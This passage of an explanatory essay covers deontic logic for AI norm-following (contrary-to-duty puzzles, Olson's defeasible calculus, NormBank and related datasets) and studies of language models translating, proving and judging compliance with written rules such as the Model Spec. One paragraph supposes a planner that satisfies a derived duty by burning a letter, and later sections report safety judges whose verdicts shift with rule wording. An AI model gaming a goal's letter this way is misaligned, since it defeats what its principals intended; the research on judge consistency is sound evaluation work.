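| v → O(t) | ¬v → O(¬t) | The norm in favour of telling her follows from ¬v |

The last two results are wrong because each norm should add something. They arise because logicians define an "if … then" sentence as true whenever its "if" part is false. By that definition, "if you visit, you ought to insult her" is also true if you stay at home.

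Conditional norms avoid the problem by not using "if … then" at all. The three norms become O(v), O(t | v) and O(¬t | ¬v), and a single ranking of worlds makes all of them true:

| Rank | World |
|---|---|
| 1 | You visit and tell her |
| 2 | You visit without telling her |
| 3 | You stay at home and don't tell her |
| 4 | You stay at home but tell her you are coming |

You visit in the best world overall. You tell her in the best of the worlds where you visit, and you don't tell her in the best of the worlds where you stay at home. All of this is consistent with the fact that you stay at home.

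But the contradiction returns if a program uses both kinds of detachment to derive unconditional duties. Factual detachment gives O(¬t) because you are not visiting, while deontic detachment gives O(t) because you ought to visit. A program that uses only factual detachment, as Olson recommends, reaches the sensible conclusion that you shouldn't tell her. But it still has O(v), and if it combines duties as in the table above, it derives a duty to visit unannounced, which is only the second-best option.

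Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a more recent approach that derives O(v ∧ t) instead of O(t). You have a duty to visit and tell her, but no separate duty to tell her, so nothing conflicts with O(¬t). This requires giving up the rule that a duty to do two things implies a duty to do each of them.

Adding dates to the logic solves only some versions of the puzzle. You would tell your friend before the visit, so a logic with dates could say that one duty lapses as another begins. Pigozzi and van der Torre agree that this works for some versions, such as one in which a robbery comes before its punishment. Dates don't help with a version by Prakken and Sergot in which everything is true at once: there ought to be no dog; if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign; if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign; and there is a dog.

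### Violations and exceptions

Contrary-to-duty norms are easy to confuse with exceptions, since both apply in special circumstances. A contrary-to-duty norm, such as "If you do blend at 5am, close the kitchen door", is for someone who is breaking another norm. An exception, such as "If you live alone in a farmhouse, you may blend at 5am", describes when that other norm doesn't apply. Someone in a flat who blends at 5am with the door closed therefore still owes the neighbours an apology.

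Prakken and Sergot's rules for holiday cottages include both an exception and a rule that applies when another rule has been broken. There ought to be no fence; if there is a fence, it ought to be white; and if the cottage is near a cliff, there ought to be a fence. A white fence in a meadow is still a violation, but a less serious one than a fence of another color. A fence at the edge of a cliff is not a violation, because the third rule is an exception to the first.

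Some defeasible logics handle both cases by withdrawing the original norm. According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, once there is a fence, a program using such a logic no longer derives that there should be no fence. It then has no record of the violation and no basis for suggesting that the fence be taken down. A kitchen robot with the same fault would close the door as instructed and never consider turning the blender off.

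### Posting the letter, burning it and choosing

In Alf Ross's puzzle, a duty to pay tax implies a duty to pay tax or rob a bank. In another version, a duty to mail a letter, O(mail), implies a duty to mail it or burn it, O(mail ∨ burn), because any world in which you mail the letter is also a world in which you mail it or burn it. One can reply that burning the letter would still violate O(mail), which remains on the list of norms, so nobody who respects the whole list will burn it. But this reply only works for a program that checks its actions against the whole list. A planner that took O(mail ∨ burn) by itself and looked for the easiest way to satisfy it might burn the letter.

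The puzzle relies on a principle that Olson calls inheritance: if one act always involves another, a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second. The same principle causes the Good Samaritan paradox. Suppose you ought to apologise to the neighbour you woke. You can't do that without having woken a neighbour, so by inheritance you ought to wake one. Writing the norm as O(apologise | woke a neighbour) prevents this, because we then compare only worlds in which you have already woken a neighbour.

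The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes both puzzles as problems about inheritance, along with free-choice permission, in which people who hear "You may have tea or coffee" take either to be allowed, though P(tea ∨ coffee) doesn't guarantee it. It seems natural to repair this by adding a rule that P(a ∨ b) implies both P(a) and P(b), but the result is disastrous:

1. Suppose you may have tea, so P(tea) is true.
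2. Some acceptable world contains tea, and that world also contains "tea or a 5am smoothie". So P(tea ∨ smoothie) is true.
3. By the new rule, P(smoothie) is true.

Any other act could replace the smoothie, so if one act were permitted, every act would be. A logician who wants to keep the rule has to give up step 2, and with it the standard definition of permission. It is still simpler to write P(tea) ∧ P(coffee). This formula doesn't imply that a guest may have both drinks, and most hosts who offer tea or coffee don't mean that either.

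### Olson's three kinds of conflict

Inheritance is also useful, because it can reveal that two norms conflict when their wording has little in common. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, use it to work out what one person currently wants from a series of things she has said. Olson's thesis contains a corrected version of the rules. He sorts conflicts by how the two acts are related:

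| Kind of conflict | Relation between the acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They are the same | "Do not cook" and "You may cook" |
| Indirect | One is a kind of the other | "Do not cook vegetables" and "You may cook in the kitchen" |
| Intersecting | They overlap, but neither includes the other | "Do not cook in the kitchen" and "You should help" |

In each pair, the norms can conflict only where both apply. The direct pair conflicts everywhere, the indirect pair conflicts over cooking vegetables in the kitchen, and the intersecting pair conflicts over helping someone to cook in the kitchen.

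The calculus keeps what a person has said separate from what she presumably believes, and it records when she said it. It infers beliefs by inheritance, but only if nothing she has said since contradicts the inference. For example, if a flatmate says on Monday, "Don't make noise before seven", and on Friday, "You may run the blender whenever you like", the calculus does not infer that she objects to the blender before seven.

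1. Blending is a way of making noise. From Monday's statement alone, a program would infer that blending before seven is forbidden.
2. Friday's statement makes blending optional, so it isn't forbidden.
3. Friday's statement is later and concerns a kind of noise, so it blocks the inference for blending and for every kind of blending.
4. It doesn't block the inference for drilling, which stays forbidden before seven.

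The program has added an exception without anyone rewriting the original norm. If the flatmate had made the two statements in the opposite order, the ban on noise would have cancelled the permission to blend.

The order doesn't always matter, as Olson's own examples show:

| Statements | Verdict where both apply | Does the order matter? |
|---|---|---|
| "You must help cook on Monday" and "You cannot help cook in the morning" | The later statement prevails | Yes |
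| "You cannot cook vegetables on Monday" and "You must help cook vegetables in the morning" | The later statement prevails | Yes |
| "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning" | Cooking vegetables is forbidden | No |
| "You cannot cook vegetables on Monday" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional" | Helping to cook vegetables is forbidden | No |

Designers of systems with many interacting programs often resolve conflicts by preferring the more specific norm. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus call that strategy a red herring. It seems to explain why the ban on vegetables prevails over the duty to cook, but they argue that there was never a conflict, because anyone can do both by cooking something else. When two norms really do conflict, they say, the later one prevails. (Olson's thesis is inconsistent about the last pair in the table. The text says that such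 norms don't truly conflict, while a summary table counts one of the two orders as a conflict. The verdict is the same either way.)

This argument works for kinds of act but less well for conditions. Suppose someone says, "You may blend if you're alone", and later, "Don't blend early in the morning." Both statements concern the same act, so they conflict directly and the later one prevails. The program concludes that the resident of the farmhouse may not blend at 5am. Most listeners would assume that the earlier exception still held. A defeasible logic that ranks rules would preserve the exception whichever statement came first.

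Preferring the latest statement makes sense when one person changes her mind, but little sense for a community's norms, which mostly have no dates. Olson says explicitly that this calculus covers only a single speaker. He handles groups with a separate theory, which he hasn't yet combined with the calculus.

He lists other limits. The calculus needs the speaker's sentences already translated into formulas, and it needs the background knowledge that reveals conflicts, such as the fact that blenders are noisy. It assumes that nobody says two inconsistent things at the same moment. It may also never finish, because checking that nothing contradicts an inference can mean checking infinitely many acts and contexts. His working program therefore uses a simplified version. His evidence for the calculus consists of proofs that it returns the verdicts he considers intuitive, rather than tests of whether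 people would reach the same verdicts.

Olson's calculus keeps the inheritance principle, which says that if an act is obligatory, so is anything it entails. In Ross's puzzle, this principle leads from an obligation to mail a letter to an obligation to mail it or burn it. The calculus mostly avoids the puzzle because its norms can apply only to single named acts, and "mail or burn" isn't one.

### Collecting the conditions

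All these logics need someone to supply the conditions and exceptions. Two projects from 2023 tried to collect them on a large scale, one with menus of fixed conditions and the other in free text.

Ziems and colleagues built NormBank, a collection of 155,000 norms for about 70,000 situations. They borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that people in everyday life resemble actors on a stage. Each situation has a setting, such as a restaurant, and may also specify the surroundings, the people's roles, their personal attributes and what else they are doing. The language model GPT-3 generated possible roles and behaviours for each setting. Crowd workers in the United States then described circumstances in which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. They chose conditions from menus or added their own, and joined them with "and" or "or".

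The workers had to produce contrasting cases for the same behaviour. Drinking coffee in a café is expected of a customer but unexpected of a barista who is working. A blender entry in this style might read:

| Setting | Behaviour | Conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of flats | Running a blender | Time is early morning AND neighbours are sleeping | Unexpected |
| Block of flats | Running a blender | Time is afternoon | Okay |

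This form keeps the simplicity of a label and states the conditions that an ordinary label leaves out. A program can find every norm that depends on sleeping neighbours without interpreting free text, but it still can't work out the label for a new combination of conditions from its parts. NormBank has 404 conditions for surroundings, 928 roles and 578 attributes, so choosing one of each gives about 217 million combinations for a single behaviour. Many would be absurd, but the sensible ones must still far outnumber the situations in the collection. The researchers hoped that models trained on NormBank would generalise to the rest. The best of three small models chose the right label for unseen behaviours and settings 75% of the time, which is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

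When other people checked a sample, a majority judged only 55% of the human-written situations fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to differences in what people know. One worker marked honouring one's ancestors at the Cambodian New Year as normal for Cambodians, while another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. The figure for GPT-3's situations was higher, at 61%, but the researchers thought these were more conventional, and conventional cases are easier to get right and less useful for learning about exceptions.

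The labels are also ambiguous, because "expected" can mean either required by duty or very probable, and "unexpected" can mean either forbidden or merely unlikely. Reading a dictionary on a bus is unlikely, but no norm forbids it.

Ziems and colleagues also admit that, although any condition can in theory be built from "and" and "or", the logic for some situations may be too hard for a person to formulate, or the list of conditions too long to be practical. Some roles and behaviours are also hard to describe briefly.

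Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* that fixed categories break a context into fragments. They took actions from the rules of thumb that Forbes and colleagues collected. For each action, they added free-text contexts that make it more or less acceptable, with a reason for each context. Setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". The collection has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions.

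Language models wrote the contexts, in a process that repeated itself:

1. GPT-3 wrote 212,000 contexts and reasons for 60,000 actions.
2. A second model, trained on human ratings, discarded the poor ones and left 85,000.
3. A much smaller model learned from these and wrote up to ten contexts in each direction for new actions.
4. The rating model filtered the results again, and another program removed duplicates, which it identified by checking whether two contexts implied each other.
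5. The small model trained on what was left, and the researchers repeated steps 3 and 4 before a final, stricter round of filtering.

Human raters judged 1,000 samples and accepted 85.9% of the contexts and 98.5% of the reasons. These rates are not directly comparable with NormBank's 55%, because raters here only had to say whether a context moved the judgment in the stated direction, which is easier than deciding whether a label is correct. All three raters agreed on 57% of the contexts.

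Some of the failed contexts were irrelevant, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship", and others were far-fetched, such as a chess team made up of people convicted of serious crimes. Some had the opposite of the requested effect. When prompted for a context that would make offering people money less acceptable, the model suggested that the recipient was in financial difficulty. The contexts may also reflect GPT-3's Western outlook. The small model's first suggestion for making a lack of free speech less acceptable was "in a workplace setting" for Japan, Britain and the United States, but it gave different answers for China, India and Russia.

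Each context is marked as making an action more or less acceptable, but these directions combine no better than labels do. Camping makes it more acceptable to set a fire, and a field of dry grass makes it less acceptable. Those two directions don't settle whether you may light a fire while camping in a field of dry grass, because the answer depends on how fast dry grass burns. For that reason, Rao, Jiang and colleagues wanted their collection to include combined contexts like this one.

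## What can be checked in each form

Suppose the residents of a block of flats give a kitchen robot a written list of their norms, including the one about the blender. They might want to check three things:

- compliance: whether a particular act, such as this morning's smoothie, followed the norms on the list;
- consistency: whether it is possible to follow all the norms on the list;
- fidelity: whether the list matches what the residents expect of one another.

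A program can do some of these checks by following fixed rules. Others need a person or a language model to judge what the words mean or what the facts are.

| Check | Sentence | Label | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Needs a judge | Mechanical for an act that already has a label; needs a judge for any other | Mechanical once someone supplies the facts |
| Consistency | Needs a judge | Mechanical for two labels on the same description; otherwise impossible from the labels alone | Mechanical in simple logics |
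| Fidelity | Needs the residents | Needs the residents' votes, after which the comparison is mechanical | Needs the residents and someone to translate for them |

In all three forms, checking fidelity requires comparing the list with something outside it.

### A valid proof about a sleeping neighbour

Suppose the robot has two rules about early blending:

n1: early, others asleep ⇒ F(blend)

n2: early, others awake ⇒ P(blend)

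At 5am a resident asks for a smoothie. A light is on next door, so the robot records that the neighbours are awake.

1. "Early" is on record, from the clock.
2. "Others awake" is on record, from the light.
3. Both premises of n2 hold, so n2 applies.
4. "Others asleep" is not on record, so n1 does not apply.
5. The verdict is P(blend).

A theorem prover, a program that finds and checks proofs, can certify that a verdict follows from the rules and the recorded facts. For example, it can certify that blending is permitted, given that it is early and the others are awake. Suppose a neighbour was recorded as awake because her lamp was on, but she had fallen asleep and the blender wakes her. Running the proof again won't reveal the mistake, because the prover takes the recorded facts as given.

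When the neighbour complains, the residents can still use the proof to see which two recorded facts the verdict depended on, find the false one and stop relying on the light.

### Consistent norms that conflict on a particular morning

In standard deontic logic, a program can quickly detect that O(blend) and F(blend) contradict each other. Conditional norms need a more careful check. O(blend | promised) and F(blend | early and others asleep) are consistent because a single ranking of worlds can make both true, since the best world with a promise may be one where the resident blends at noon. But if a resident has promised a smoothie for 5am and the neighbours are asleep, a program that uses factual detachment will derive both O(blend) and F(blend). The program can find such conflicts in advance by trying all eight combinations of the three conditions (promised, early, others asleep). Only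 the combination in which all three hold produces a conflict.

When norms are written as plain sentences, a judge has to notice the conflicts between them. The 292,000 rules of thumb that Forbes and colleagues collected form about 43 billion pairs, and even comparing every pair would miss conflicts that arise only among three or more rules. For example, a host who has only whole beans can follow any two of these rules but not all three: "Offer an early guest fresh coffee or a smoothie", "Don't run the blender before seven" and "Don't run the coffee grinder before seven".

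Two norms on the list can conflict even when both are recorded accurately. If the residents expect people both to keep promises and to be quiet at dawn, a coder who deletes one of these norms makes the list more consistent but less accurate.

### Asking the residents

Fidelity is easiest to check for labels. The residents vote on an act, and a program compares the result with the stored label. Residents can also read a plain sentence and say whether they agree, though two who agree may have understood it differently.

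Most residents can't read a formula, so someone has to translate it into English, and a mistake in the translation could hide a mismatch between the formula and the residents' norm. Testing the formula's verdicts may be safer. A program can work out what F(blend | early and others asleep) implies for blending at noon, at 5am and during a fire, and the residents can say whether they agree with each verdict. They would probably object to the rule forbidding the use of the blender to wake people in a fire. But this check covers only the cases someone thinks to include, and ten yes-or-no conditions already produce 1,024 cases.

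### Translating an argument and proving it

Farjami and colleagues (January 2026) combined a language model with a theorem prover to check moral arguments. They wrote or adapted 103 cases, 47 of which concern medical ethics. The others cover classical logic, common sense, reasoning from default assumptions, and words such as "must" and "may". Each case has a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation that is supposed to connect them.

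In one case, the premise is that a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, that you should respect other people's autonomy, and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. The explanation is that the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat the patient, but it doesn't count here because the patient isn't competent to decide, so only the reason in favour of treatment remains.

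The system works as follows:

1. A language model translates the premise, explanation and hypothesis into formulas of a chosen logic, and sketches a proof.
2. Software checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premise and explanation don't contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so without this check a contradictory explanation could "prove" any hypothesis.
3. Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover, tries to derive the hypothesis from the premise and explanation.
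4. If the proof fails, the language model receives the step that failed and revises the explanation. The system can do this up to three times.

The researchers ran all 103 cases with two language models and four logics:

| Logic | Validated with DeepSeek | Validated with GPT-4o | Syntax errors with DeepSeek | Syntax errors with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 42.7% | 39.8% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
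| KD (standard deontic logic) | 76.7% | 77.7% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| DDLE (conditional norms, ranked worlds) | 60.2% | 51.5% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| DDL_CJ (conditional norms, ideal and actual duties) | 61.2% | 74.8% | 19.4% | 5.8% |

The best pairing, GPT-4o with KD, validated 80 of the 103 cases, or 77.67%. First-order logic validated far fewer, although the models made fewer syntax errors in it than in the two logics of conditional norms. Its main weakness was medical ethics, where GPT-4o validated 6 of the 47 cases, compared with 36 in KD. First-order logic has no built-in connection between having a reason to do something and being obliged to do it, so each explanation has to include one. In medical ethics, GPT-4o did slightly better with DDL_CJ than with KD, validating 39 cases.

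### What the proof leaves unchecked

A valid proof doesn't show that the formulas mean the same as the English sentences. The prompt that Farjami and colleagues used for KD, for example, tells the model to ignore tense. Suppose the premise is "If the baby is asleep, you must not run the blender. The baby was asleep." With s for the baby being asleep and b for blending, a model following that instruction might write:

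s → O(¬b)

s

The prover would correctly derive O(¬b), which forbids blending. But the baby may have woken up an hour ago. The error is in the translation, and the prover can't detect it because it receives only the formulas. The study counted valid proofs and syntax errors but did not measure how often the translations were faithful.

The explanation that is proved may also differ from the original. In the case of the feverish patient, only DDL_CJ led to a valid explanation, after GPT-4o had added that promoting wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. That view is reasonable, but someone who thinks the patient's family should decide would reject it, and the prover doesn't check whether its premises are right. The success rate therefore partly measures how well a model can find premises from which the hypothesis follows. But with GPT-4o and KD, successful cases needed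 an average of 0.6 revisions, so at least two-fifths of them must have passed without any revision.

Translation errors are easier to detect when the correct answer is known. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. Models either answered directly from the text or translated the rules and facts into a Prolog program. Many of the programs ran without trouble but returned the wrong answer.

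Results for OpenAI's o3 on the hardest baggage and tax tasks show how much the method matters. The baggage scores are percentages of correct answers, while the tax scores use a 0-to-100 measure that weights "yes" and "no" cases equally.

| Method | Baggage fees | Yes-or-no tax questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from the text | 37.8 | 59.5 |
| Writing a program | 18.5 | 32.3 |
| Writing a program after seeing examples | 90.8 | 29.5 |

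Translating the rules into programs helped greatly with baggage fees, but only when the model had seen worked examples. On the tax questions, o3 did better without translation. There were only 30 hard tax questions, so those scores are imprecise. Writing programs also made more of the failures visible. When a program doesn't run, the user knows there is a problem, whereas a wrong answer from the text may look just like a right one.

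Some models can exceed these scores when they search the rules with software tools instead of reading everything at once. In a follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), such tools raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on hard tax calculations from 30% to 60%, even with its extended reasoning switched off. The same tools made weaker models less accurate, with Qwen3.5-35B falling from 34% to 11%.

### Testing the steps of normative reasoning

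A model that judges compliance without a prover has to draw the inferences itself. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models did this. In one task, with 640 problems, the model had to decide whether a single premise about an obligation or permission implied a conclusion. For example, "You are not required to attend the meeting" implies "You are permitted not to attend the meeting". The other task had 480 syllogisms, which have two premises. Both tasks included sentences that agree with common sense, contradict it, or use made-up words.

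Accuracy on the single-premise problems was as follows:

| Model | No examples | With examples | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.8% | 94.1% | 80.8% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

On the syllogisms, GPT-4o scored 78.3% without examples and 92.3% with them. Negation caused much of the difficulty. A typical invalid argument is "If others are asleep, you must not blend. Nobody is asleep. So blending is not forbidden." The conclusion doesn't follow, because a landlord may have banned blenders altogether. Without examples, GPT-4o also got 94% of the single-premise problems right when they agreed with common sense, but only 72% when they contradicted it.

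The most surprising errors involved the step from obligation to permission. GPT-4o accepted it only 57% of the time without examples, although it always accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Some of these errors are debatable because the benchmark uses "You can choose to" to express permission. The expected answer is therefore that if you have a duty to look after your health, you "can choose to" do so. GPT-4o's stated reason for rejecting this was that "can choose to" makes the act optional, and many English speakers would agree.

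The benchmark also departs from standard deontic logic in places. It counts the inference from "You must mail the letter" to "You must mail the letter or burn it" as invalid, although the standard system makes it valid, a result known as Ross's puzzle. Without examples, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 40% of such problems. On the other 60%, it gave the answer a prover using KD would give, which the benchmark marked wrong. With examples, GPT-4o scored 100%, but one of the examples was the letter problem with its expected answer.

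Ozeki and colleagues chose this answer because most people find the inference odd. That is sensible for a model that talks to people, but the score then reflects both logical accuracy and agreement with ordinary intuition. Two other patterns, both about permissions with "or", are also scored by intuition. These two and the letter pattern make up a quarter of the 640 problems.

Newer models do much better on at least one related task. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) used the Wason selection task, a psychological test of which facts must be checked to find out whether a rule has been broken. A blender version could have four cards, each recording one morning, with whether someone blended on one side and whether any neighbours were asleep on the other. The visible sides read "blended", "did not blend", "someone was asleep"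 and "everyone was awake". To find out whether anyone broke the rule against blending while others sleep, you need to turn over only "blended" and "someone was asleep", because the other two cards can't reveal a violation.

One test used 80 problems about obligations and prohibitions, three-quarters of which contained negated conditions or requirements. Without examples, gpt-oss-120b solved all of them and Qwen3-32B solved 98.8%. Both are trained to reason before answering. Models without this training scored between 17.5% and 77.5%. These results show that the trouble GPT-4o's generation had with negation is not a fixed limit of language models. Newer models may still make some of the errors found in the earlier benchmark, because that benchmark used a different task.

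### Judging compliance directly from prose

A language model can also read a list of plain sentences and decide whether an act complies, without translating them into formulas. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested how consistently six models do this. The models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 500 scenarios against 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec.

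Each model judged whether a scenario violated the whole list and, in separate calls, whether it violated each rule. With 1 for "violated", ½ for "unsure" and 0 for "not violated", a consistent judge satisfies:

verdict on the whole list = highest verdict on any single rule

In one scenario, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and an AI system replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply violated a rule against giving regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but found no violation when it judged the whole list of rules.

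The models were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. They usually found fewer violations of a rule when it appeared in the full list. This affected some of the Model Spec's most important rules, including one about preventing imminent harm, as well as style rules such as being concise.

The models judged the rules differently when they read them together. They weren't simply bad at combining verdicts, because when they had to judge every rule in the same response as the whole list, their overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones. Making them go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency for three models but increased it for two. Training a judge to be consistent helped, as did revising the rules to make their interactions explicit.

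Liao and colleagues call the change leniency, but a model may instead be too strict when it sees one rule alone. There are no agreed correct answers to test either explanation against. Some of the growth in inconsistency could also come from false alarms in the separate calls. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 2% of single-rule calls, independently for each rule, it would find at least one violation in 68% of harmless scenarios with 57 rules. Whatever the cause, a designer can't assume that checking rules separately will give the same result as checking the whole list. With defeasible formulas, another rule can also change the verdict, but the proof shows which one did.

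A judge's verdict can also depend on how someone has worded the rules. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models decide whether AI agents had behaved safely under a written policy. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" or by moving the exceptions to the beginning. Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers subtracted that effect:

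excess changes = changes after rewording − changes when repeating the same prompt

Among four small models, rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this baseline. The judges did take the policy into account, since replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess changes after rewording, so this problem may be shrinking. A prover always gives the same verdict for equivalent formulas, such as F(blend) and O(¬blend), but a model may translate two English versions of the norm into formulas that are not equivalent.

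Different models can also disagree about the same text. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full Model Spec and asked whether various responses complied. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the wording. The paper used scenarios designed to force trade-offs between values, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary cases. Reddit's audit of its moderation rules found similar instability in contested cases, even within a single model.

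People disagree about compliance too. *SpecEval* (2025) had three people judge whether each of 60 responses complied with a statement from the Model Spec. On average, the model judges agreed with each person at least as well as the other people did. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The kappas were low for people and models alike, partly because most responses complied. If two judges each call 95% of responses compliant, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so 93% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.26. Sixty responses are too few to show that models can replace human judges, but low agreement alone doesn't show that the models are worse.

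In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), several recent models made very similar moderation decisions under a written policy, but they cited only a few of its rules. Their agreement therefore provides little evidence about how they would apply the rest. The models also differed systematically. For example, Gemma 4 classified many posts as intolerance or threats that Gemini 3.5 classified as merely "rude".
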